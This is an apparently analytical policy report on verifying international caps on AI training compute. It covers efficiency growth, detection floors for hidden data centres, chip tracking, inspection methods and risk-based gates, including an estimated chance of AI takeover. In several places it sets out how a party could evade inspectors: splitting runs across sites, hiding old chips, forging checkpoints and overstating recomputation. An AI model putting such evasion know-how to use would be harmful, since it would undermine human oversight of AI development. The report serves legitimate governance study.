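Post-training is one reason that models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ in capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on several benchmarks even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training a smaller model. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, improved on some tests about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute.

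A limit on post-training therefore has to be much lower than one on pre-training, and it may still permit a lot of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1 per cent is 10^23, which is the strict post-training threshold that Scher and colleagues propose. A company could fine-tune such a model within that limit, although it would need inspectors' approval for any run above 10^22.

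Developers can also improve results after training ends by having a model reason for longer, or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole in training thresholds, because the developer gains capability without adding training operations. A company that had reached the cap could keep improving its service by using more compute on each answer.

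*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a broader measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and of the compute used to run the model. This would capture some of the trade-off between the two, but nobody could calculate the sum before training began, because the compute spent on answers depends on what users do later. The measure also wouldn't solve the problem of technical progress, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run a model as well as to train it.

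MIRI worries less about this omission when it estimates the catch-up rate. It cites a paper in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and argues that at such prices what matters is whether a model can do a task at all. That is reasonable for attacks, where a criminal can easily pay for more computation. But anyone trying to get more out of a model below the cap can also afford it.

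Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, creates a different gap. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance using 3 per cent of its training compute. Unless the rules also count the compute used to train the original, as Dalrymple's would, they leave out most of the compute that made the copy possible. DistilBERT was small and old, so the same saving might not be possible with a frontier model. Because distillation copies existing abilities, it can help lawful models catch up with models trained before the agreement, but it helps much less in going beyond them.

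### Slowing progress to protect the threshold

MIRI proposes that the parties address the effect shown in the table by slowing the growth of efficiency itself. Scher and colleagues would prohibit or control research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on methods for training a model across scattered small sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

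For runs above the monitored threshold, inspectors would compare the training code with a whitelist of approved techniques, which would probably exclude anything invented after the agreement. Inspectors who found a new method in the code would uncover forbidden research as well as a forbidden run. The agreement's technical body could also use the monitored runs to roughly estimate how fast efficiency was still growing, and adjust the thresholds accordingly.

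The 10^24 FLOP threshold makes more sense alongside these restrictions. MIRI expected an agreement to take effect one or two years after it was writing, and wanted a limit low enough to allow for progress before then. It also thinks today's best models may be close to having dangerous abilities, such as helping novices build biological weapons or doing AI research unaided. It gave little weight to ease of monitoring, which would have favoured a higher threshold.

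The buffer may be smaller than it looks. If g is 3, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start of that period, three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. If g is 20, MIRI's own later estimate of the catch-up rate, it would be equivalent to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so permitted models could match many of the best existing ones before the agreement began.

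Once the agreement was in force, the research ban would have to work very well for a long time, because MIRI thinks the halt might last for decades. If the ban cut g to 1.3, a constant cap would permit only 2.2 times its original base-year compute after three years, but 190 times after twenty. At 1.1, the figure after twenty years would be about 7. The risk of MIRI's thresholds therefore depends heavily on how far the ban could cut g.

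It is doubtful that states could enforce restrictions on algorithmic research. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most 10^18 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of MIRI's monitored threshold, so researchers could do similar work in secret without starting a run that inspectors had to approve. But a ban on large runs would make it hard for them to know whether their ideas worked at scale. Ho's review cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small tests and fail in large ones.

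Scher and colleagues rely mainly on monitoring people. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections. They acknowledge that private companies already hold much of the knowledge. As a precedent, they cite the American law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it. But the courts never settled whether the government may restrict what private citizens work out for themselves, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided the question.

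Data could be harder to control than algorithms. Ho thinks most of the recent gain in efficiency comes from better data, and suppliers of training data now run billion-dollar businesses. MIRI's definition of restricted methods includes collecting and generating data. But a set of difficult medical questions might improve either a specialised medical model or a general one, so an inspector would have to judge how the buyer intended to use it.

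Watching researchers would also do less to enforce the research ban if AI systems could do the research, which is when efficiency might grow fastest. Scher and colleagues concede that detecting the training of a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. They thought models from August 2025 were not capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited.

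### When a schedule assumes the wrong rate

Suppose negotiators want to hold capability constant, and write a falling schedule that assumes a yearly gain of a. If the true gain is g, then after t years the cap permits

(g / a)^t

times as much base-year compute as they intended.

If the parties to an agreement assume that training efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year and the true factor is 6, the cap will be 8 times too loose after three years and 64 times too loose after six. If the true factor is 10, the cap will be about 37 times too loose after three years. Lawful models would become more capable, and inspectors who checked every run would find no violation.

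Assuming too high a rate lowers the cap more than necessary. If the negotiators assume a rate of 10 per year and the true rate is 3, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP reaches 10^21 after three years, when 3.7 × 10^22 would have been low enough. Inspectors would then have to search much smaller facilities for runs that could not reach the chosen level of capability.

Parties that agree to a rising cap have usually accepted some growth in capability, but if they misjudge the rate of efficiency progress, they will get more or less growth than they intended. If the cap rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP over three years and negotiators assume that efficiency triples each year (g = 3), they would expect the efficiency-adjusted limit to grow 270 times. If efficiency actually grows tenfold each year (g = 10), the limit would grow 10,000 times. If they instead overestimate progress, they would approve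 too small an increase, and developers would lose several years of work that every party had been willing to allow.

People who fear a catastrophe from the next generation of models have reason to assume a high rate of progress, because the parties can raise a cap that proves too tight but can't undo the training that a loose cap allowed.

A shorter schedule limits either mistake. Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50 implies that the correct cap could vary by a factor of 25 after one year. After three years, it could vary by a factor of 15,625, from 8 × 10^18 to 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP. If a formula adjusted the cap to measured progress, negotiators would not have to forecast that progress, but they would still need a reliable way to measure it, and benchmarks often become too easy within a year or two.

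The rate could also change after the parties sign. A successful research ban would lower it, while automated AI research could raise it well above anything in the historical data. In either case, a schedule could become wrong even if the parties had measured g perfectly.

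## Which thresholds can be verified

A falling cap can eventually forbid training runs that fit in buildings too small for inspectors to find. Before negotiators set a date for a lower cap, they need to know the smallest facility that could break it and what tools inspectors will have by then.

### Why hidden chips are the hard case

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory into monitored facilities, and finding undeclared capacity. They conclude that only the third becomes intractable as the threshold falls.

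Inspectors can manage monitored chips however low the cap is, because they watch each one. Koopmanschap and Barten assume a strict regime, taken largely from MIRI's draft agreement, in which every AI chip sits in a declared facility with inspectors, cameras and measuring equipment. If inspectors can't tell what some chips are doing, the operator switches them off and the inspectors check that they stay off. In the worst case, the operator cuts power to the whole site. A lower cap makes the regime more expensive, since more operators have enough chips to break the cap.

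Production of new chips can be monitored because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors can count chips as they leave these companies' plants, and if the count failed, the parties could halt production. If the threshold were low enough, a small secret factory might make enough chips to violate it, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a factory would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

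Hidden capacity is different because inspectors don't know where to look. Small facilities resemble ordinary buildings, so inspectors have far more buildings to rule out. Small facilities also employ fewer people and leave fewer public records.

If chip tracking works, inspectors need to search only for chips made before the agreement. Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

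However, knowing who owns the chips doesn't show where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15 per cent of the chips. A government with inspectors and subpoenas could locate a much larger share, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had only public sources.

### The detection floor

Satellites can find large data centres mainly because the buildings have to get rid of so much heat. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of power, nearly all of which becomes heat. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

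A facility a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and looks unremarkable from outside. Small facilities are also hard to identify from electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW.

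The 10 MW detection floor comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their floor rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that outsiders can find facilities of that size, but intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones, because they may have better methods than those in public research.

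The four misses are also too few to locate the floor precisely. Those facilities used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW. On this evidence, the floor could lie anywhere between about 3,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a facility. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors couldn't rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain. The 10,000-chip floor is therefore a reasonable working figure, although a well-equipped intelligence service might detect smaller facilities and a government determined to cheat might hide larger ones.

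### From a cap to a building

An H100 at its rated speed performs about 10^15 operations a second, so in 116 days, or about ten million seconds, it performs about 10^22. The number of chips that could reach a cap of T in that time is

N = T / 10^22.

The table applies this to the strict thresholds in published proposals and to 10^26 FLOP. Its last column summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for facilities that nobody has tried to hide.

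| Cap | H100s for a 116-day run | Power | Can outsiders find the facility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly, chiefly by satellite |
| 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes |

Inspectors who relied on finding data centers could enforce the 10^27 FLOP cap in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's proposal. They could barely enforce a threshold of 10^26 and could not enforce the 10^25 threshold that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. MIRI's limits are lower still, and ten H100s could reach its post-training threshold of 10^23 FLOP in 116 days. These limits are enforceable only if the parties know where nearly every chip is.

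A falling cap can start in the enforceable range and leave it quickly. If a cap of 10^27 FLOP falls just fast enough to hold capability constant, it reaches the 10,000-chip floor when algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold:

t = log 10 / log g.

That takes about 2.1 years if efficiency grows threefold each year (g = 3) and 1.3 years if it grows sixfold. The cap reaches the 1,000-chip level after 4.2 years in the first case and 2.6 years in the second. Within a four-year presidential term, a schedule that begins with the loosest proposed limit could therefore ban runs that inspectors can't find.

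These figures assume that chips work at their rated speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, a 116-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take 25,000 H100s, and the falling cap would reach the floor after 2.9 years at g = 3 or 1.8 years at g = 6. But a cheat could spread the run over a full year, which would take only about 8,000 H100s at the same 40 per cent, so the longer run nearly offsets the lower speed.

More efficient chips could make the cap reach the floor sooner. Satellites detect cooling equipment, so the floor depends on power rather than on the number of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI cite an estimate that the number of operations chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If a cheat could still buy new chips, the cap would reach the floor in about 1.5 years at g = 3 and one year at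 g = 6. If chip tracking worked, a hidden facility would contain only old chips, and the earlier figures would still hold.

Developers can also split one run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 100,000-chip run split across 20 data centres of 5,000 chips each. They think a government might accept a 30 per cent rise in cost to do this, though they are unsure how well such training will work at scale. If it works well, each site could be below the detection floor even if the whole run exceeded 10^27 FLOP.

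For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than looking for buildings. They add that AI uses only a small share of data-centre power, so inspectors who searched every large data centre would spend much of their time in places with no AI chips.

Chip tracking also becomes more demanding as the cap falls, because the losses that parties can tolerate depend directly on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten understate this. They accept that stealing enough chips for a violation becomes easier, but say that tracking doesn't break down at any particular cluster size. To rule out a hidden 10,000-chip cluster, parties must account for all but one in 2,000 of the 20.2 million existing chips. To rule out a 100-chip cluster, they must account for all but one in 200,000. Suppose factories ship five million chips a year and one in 10,000 goes missing. The 500 lost chips hardly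 matter under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but they are enough for five simultaneous runs of 10^24 FLOP.

Chips that inspectors miss at the start also become more useful over time. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in 116 days. If its owners keep up with new methods and g is 3, the same run two years later will be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the base year.

A rising cap makes secret facilities easier to find because they must be larger to exceed it. When the cap goes from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, the smallest facility that can exceed it in 116 days grows from 100 chips to 10,000. Inspectors can then spend less effort looking for secret facilities and more on monitoring lawful ones.

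### Checking what declared chips do

Counting chips takes little new technology. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with a register and install cameras to make sure nobody moves the chips. Finding out what the chips are calculating is much harder, because training a model and running a finished one use the same basic arithmetic.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in principle check compliance by itself, and together they would make cheating much harder.

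| Layer | How it works | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip produces a signed record of the code and data it used | Unsolved technical problems; existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Engineers would have to redesign nearby hardware for the strongest versions |
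| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs, and inspectors repeat some of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected channels | Ready to use, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and well established, but of uncertain effectiveness |
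| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence with or without cooperation | Well established, but of uncertain effectiveness |

To repeat declared work, inspectors need the operator to save the training data and settings, along with copies of the model made at regular intervals. They choose a few intervals at random, rerun the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and check that the result approximately matches the next saved copy. This takes far less computing power than repeating the whole run. An operator might forge copies that pass this check, so inspectors would also need tests for forgeries.

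They would then add up the work they had confirmed and subtract it from what the chips could have done. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the operator would pass. This method is inexact because, as Scher and Thiergart explain, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that nominally takes 10^25 FLOP may use 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could overstate how much computation it repeated and use the difference for something else.

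Inspectors could instead restrict the connections between chips. Training on thousands of chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, but a group of a few dozen or a few hundred chips can answer users' questions and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. Inspectors can check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. The slow connections might interfere with lawful services that handle images or video, and better methods of distributed training might let developers train across many groups despite them.

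Restricting connections between groups of chips would work better for a high cap than a low one. A group of 128 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 116 days without any outside connection, so the restriction could prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^24.

Power measurements have a similar precision problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that programs have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signs. But the operators in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against deliberate evasion.

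Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which at the rate in the table means runs of at least about 10^25 FLOP. They expect analog sensors to suit cases where a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. If inspectors can't account for 5 per cent of the work in a 100,000-chip data centre, that is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could complete a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 116 days. To rule out a run above a cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same period, the unaccounted share would have to be below 0.1 per cent.

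Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore right that monitored chips can stay controllable under a low cap, but only if inspectors can watch each chip closely or switch it off. When inspectors estimate a facility's total from outside, a lower cap makes their work harder.

The layers that rely on people also work best for large projects. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. A secret project of that size would have many potential whistleblowers. A small, carefully chosen team would have fewer, and automating AI research could reduce the number further.

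Baker and colleagues note that a verification regime is only about as good as its weakest part, because a rational violator will cheat where detection is least likely. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres is worth much less if a secret one is easier to build.

### Steps that would come due too early

Several basic methods could be ready within a year of a decision to use them. Others need years of research and manufacturing. Scher and Thiergart gave these rough estimates in November 2024:

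| Method | Estimated time to prepare |
|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Under 1 year |
| Restricted connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year |
| Power patterns recorded while inspectors review the code | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof case added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| Timed signals that confirm a chip's location | 2 to 4 years |
| Repeating declared work | 1 to 5 years |
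| New chips with stronger security, in widespread use | 2 to 5 years |

Baker and colleagues expect that a government determined to cheat could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also say the most precise external monitoring might need a device for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions of them. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Research funding has been far smaller, with one programme for such devices receiving $4.1 million in 2024.

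The longest estimate is for meters inside chips that would count operations directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a forecast that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. As of April 2026, the author still classed these meters as needing research and development.

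Suppose the parties start all this work on the day they sign, and adopt a cap of 10^27 FLOP that falls to hold capability constant. If g is 6, the cap reaches the detection floor after 1.3 years, when the parties can rely on little more than registers, physical counts and restricted connections. If g is 3, it reaches the floor after 2.1 years. Tamper-proof cases might be ready by then, but new secure chips would be in widespread use only if everything went as fast as Scher and Thiergart thought possible. Meters would not be widespread until at least five and a half years after signing. By then, if g is 3, the cap would have fallen to about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and roughly 240 H100s could complete a run of that size in 116 days.

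Better hardware wouldn't solve the problem of old hidden chips either. Inspectors must find a chip before they can fit it with a tamper-proof case. New chips could be designed to stop working without a valid licence, which would make them useless in a secret facility, but chips built before the agreement would keep running. Steps below the detection floor therefore depend on a thorough search for existing chips at the start of the agreement.

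A rising cap needs different tools. In the earlier example, the limit goes from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP after three years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that tamper-proof cases should be ready by then, but new secure chips and a reliable way to repeat declared work may not be. If either was late, the schedule would still make much larger facilities lawful on the set date. Under Dalrymple's rules, the limit starts to rise the day after it takes effect, so the first increases would depend entirely on existing methods. An adaptive agreement could allow each increase only once the tools are ready.

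The estimates also assume attackers like today's. Scher and Thiergart's hardest case is a cyber operation comparable to about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. They suggest that if AI systems matched human experts, such an operation might resemble one with 100,000 people. Hardware that took five years to design and distribute could then be insecure by the time it was in place.

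Parties can still verify some things before the hardware is ready. Scher and Thiergart's central argument is that access can often replace technology. If nobody has built a chip that can prove what it ran, inspectors can go to the data centre and read the code, provided the operator lets them.

### Assurance and secrecy

Giving inspectors enough access to verify one side's compliance may also reveal how that side's best systems work. Inspectors who read training code can learn valuable methods, and a device that monitors chips might also be able to copy data or sabotage the chips. American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over a similar problem with inspections for a nuclear test ban. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures, AI code and models could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

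A government might therefore refuse inspections even if it intended to keep its promises. This objection should matter most to the country that is ahead, because it has more secrets to lose. A government that plans to cheat could also use it as an excuse, and its rival couldn't easily tell whether the objection was sincere.

Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors can get an answer without seeing the underlying information. The operator would send encrypted code and data to a small group of trusted computers, which would run an agreed test and release only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". The inspectors would supply and protect the computers, and the operator would control everything that left the building. In a related pilot, the UK's AI Security Institute used security features in existing chips to run confidential evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

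This greatly reduces the amount of information at risk, but both sides have to trust the hardware. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these security features in 2024. A successful pilot between cooperative organisations is also weak evidence of how well the system would withstand a hostile intelligence service. A short result is only as reliable as the test that produced it, and inspectors following up something suspicious will need to see more than that result.

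Scher and Thiergart would also restrict inspectors who had seen sensitive code. They might live at the site for a time, with limited communication with their own country. If AI was advancing quickly, what they had learned could be out of date within months or a couple of years. These restrictions would work less well under MIRI's draft agreement, because a successful ban on algorithmic research would keep the secrets valuable for much longer.

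Inspectors don't need constant access to the code. They could review it once, while a lawful program ran on harmless data, and record the program's pattern of power use. Afterwards they would monitor only the power and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about this method but don't know how much the patterns vary in practice. The operator would also have to show its code again whenever it introduced a new type of work.

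The locations of chips are less sensitive than what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could help an enemy choose targets. A register of AI chips would require a similar disclosure, and governments might accept it well before they allow foreigners to inspect training code.

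If a schedule lowers the cap in steps, each party would have to reveal more at every step, often in return for less confidence that its rival was complying. At 10^27 FLOP, inspectors can concentrate on a fairly small number of very large sites. As the cap falls, they need access to smaller sites, some of which belong to armed forces or run classified government networks. They also need more detail from each site, because a smaller forbidden run is harder to spot among lawful work.

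If the cap rises over time, inspections are most intrusive at the start. A limit of 10^24 FLOP requires inspectors to account for groups of about 100 chips when the parties trust each other least and have only the simplest tools. If they get through that period, higher caps would let them ignore small sites and rely more on equipment that protects secrets. The difficulty is persuading two rivals to accept the most intrusive inspections first.

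## Making each step depend on a test

To make a step wait until inspectors are ready, or until models seem safe enough, negotiators have to decide what to measure, who measures it and what result counts as a pass. They must also choose carefully what happens by default when the result is unclear, since this is common in tests of AI systems.

Under a "hold" default, the threshold stays where it is until the test is passed. Under an "advance" default, it moves as planned unless the test is clearly failed. Which default is more cautious depends on whether the cap is due to rise or fall. If it is due to rise from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, holding keeps runs between those sizes illegal. If it is due to fall from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP, holding keeps runs between those sizes legal, while advancing may ban runs that nobody can detect.

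### Testing the inspectors' tools

An appendix to MIRI's draft agreement contains a simple verification gate. Scher and colleagues imagine the United States and China approaching an agreement in six stages. In the first, the two governments issue a joint declaration and begin research on verification. In the second, they exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate the ban on training above the strict threshold and test their methods for checking what chips are doing. The limits take effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then, eventually, building it.

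Scher and colleagues call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They put the test before the limits but don't say how well the methods must perform or what happens if the two governments disagree about the result. A government that disliked the limits could keep calling the methods inadequate for years.

Negotiators could base a pass mark on staged violations. One country would secretly run forbidden training on some of its declared chips, and the other's inspectors would try to find it. If the inspectors caught all of 20 staged violations, their true detection rate could still be as low as 86 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate was at least 95 per cent, they would have to catch 59 in a row. A government that planned to cheat would also keep its best method of hiding violations out of the trials.

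Registering chips offers something easier to count. Scher and colleagues set target dates for bringing groups of chips under monitoring, starting with the largest:

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each target falls about when a cluster of that size could complete a run at the strict threshold. If inspectors reached the 1,000-chip clusters on day 30 instead of day 10, an undeclared cluster of that size could already have completed two such runs.

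These targets are dates, but the parties could make them conditions by postponing any lower threshold until inspectors had met the targets for the clusters it covers. The parties would have to base the required percentage on chips in sales records, such as 99.9 per cent of those sold, because inspectors can't count clusters they haven't found.

If the limits take effect only once the tools work, developers can keep training the models that the agreement is meant to prevent. If the limits take effect sooner, each side has to trust the other until the tools are ready, and some are years away.

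### Testing what models can do

A capability gate requires testing the models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" built around such tests. A compute threshold would determine which projects need scrutiny. Government AI safety institutes would then test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings, while accredited auditors would examine the company's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure that development paused.

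The treaty's default rule for unclear results is ambiguous. It calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that an unclear result should stop the work. But it requires a pause only if they determine that the model does pose such a risk, which suggests that work continues after an unclear result. Treaty drafters would have to choose between these rules, and their choice would affect the outcome of many real cases.

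Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views of who has to prove what. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should have to supply evidence that it is safe, as companies in other high-risk industries normally do. Miotti and Wasil would most like to see an explanation of how a model reaches its conclusions, but they accept that nobody can yet provide one, so no model would pass if a treaty required it.

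In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an earlier scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, developers who have paused stay paused by default and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several companies, and all the companies pause if any model fails. No company then gains from a rival's failure, but one careless company can stop all the others.

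Choosing who runs the tests is harder between rival states. Scholefield and colleagues report that safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so each would have to accept the others' results. China has no official institute, but five Chinese bodies together do similar work. Any change to a shared cap might therefore depend on the United States and China each testing their own models. MIRI's draft avoids this by having the agreement's own technical body run the tests.

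A gate can trigger a restriction as well as lift one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggested in 2026 that governments identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into serving customers, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main centre of AI expertise, would write the thresholds after consulting companies and outside evaluators.

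IFP argues that people who disagree about how far automation will speed up AI research could still agree on a threshold. This is plausible, since sceptics think it will never be crossed. But under IFP's plan, crossing the threshold triggers only "consideration" of a change, and IFP does not ask the government or companies to commit to one in advance. An agreement on these terms would require very little of the sceptics and offer very little to the people who are worried.

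*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes binding rules on how companies use their chips, without a fixed cap on the size of a run. The group calls the rules tentative and wrote them for the United States alone, though it hopes they would lead to an international agreement.

One option is to divide a company's computing power between uses. For example, at least 70 per cent would go to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors might not be able to tell safety research from other research, so the company would have to publish nearly everything it did with the safety share. If it used that share to improve its models, it would pay for all the research and its competitors would get the results. The government would measure the capability of the best models, including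 unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if the rules weren't working as intended. The proposal doesn't specify how much the shares should change for a given change in capability.

That omission matters because a fixed share permits larger runs as a company grows. A company with 100,000 H100s could put 5,000 of them into capability research, enough for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 116 days. If it doubled its chips, it could double the run without breaking the rule. The shares would have to shrink as companies expanded, even if algorithms did not improve.

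Another option is to let companies use a model to help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would need to know a model's age rather than its exact ability, which makes this the easier rule to apply. They would still have to decide what counts as helping with AI research, and drafters would have to say whether a little extra fine-tuning restarts the nine months.

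The delay has more effect when progress is faster. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models have recently improved by 0.55 units a year. At that pace, a nine-month-old model is about 0.4 units behind the best one, which is three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If progress became five times faster, it would be about 2 units behind. The AI Futures Project therefore hopes that people who doubt AI will soon speed up its own development might accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. The project also mentions a true capability gate, which would limit the measured ability of models used in research, but considers it more complicated.

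The project would begin aggressive pacing once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. It warns that AI may already have passed more dangerous levels by the time people agree it has reached this one. An agreement that requires proof before tightening a cap runs the same risk, because development continues while people collect and debate the evidence.

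### Setting a maximum risk

The AI Futures Project uses compute shares and delays as proxies for the chance of catastrophe, which it would ideally limit directly. Several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the risk that a company's work posed over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a legal maximum. Under an international agreement, the parties could raise a compute cap only if the estimate for larger runs also stayed below that maximum.

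In the project's example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The example also assumes that regulation could cut this chance to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, regulators could then allow each a takeover risk of roughly 1 per cent a month.

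The sum works if the whole process still takes 18 months. Treating each company's risk in each month as independent, the total is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42 per cent.

But the rule is meant to slow companies down, and if the process took 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60 per cent. Keeping the total at 40 per cent would require a limit of 0.57 per cent a month. So a monthly maximum limits the total risk only if drafters also set how long it applies. The project adds that the early months would probably be safer than the later ones, so the legal maximum would have to be above the 1 per cent average.

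The project admits that even 1 per cent is an extraordinarily high risk to permit. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure for each hour of flight. The project also thinks that companies might struggle to stay below 1 per cent, because they would need reliable plans for surprises such as a training run that produced a far more capable model than expected.

In return, the rule gives companies credit for real precautions, whereas a compute cap treats careful and reckless companies alike. A company that chose a safer but less efficient design, or withdrew a model it had caught misbehaving, would lower its estimated risk and could do more elsewhere.

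The project lists several objections to its own idea. The rule would need competent assessors and a government that listened to them. It also depends on a numerical estimate of risk, which an assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does not include. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe. A government could use the assessors' judgement to punish a company it disliked, and such bias is hard to prove, whereas a compute limit applies to everyone equally. The rule would also give companies little reason to fund safety research that takes years to produce results.

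Experience would also rarely show which assessor was right. Suppose one puts the risk of disaster at 1 per cent per company per month and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. After 18 months without disaster at three companies, the evidence would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.6. The two could disagree tenfold for the whole life of the agreement without either being clearly wrong.

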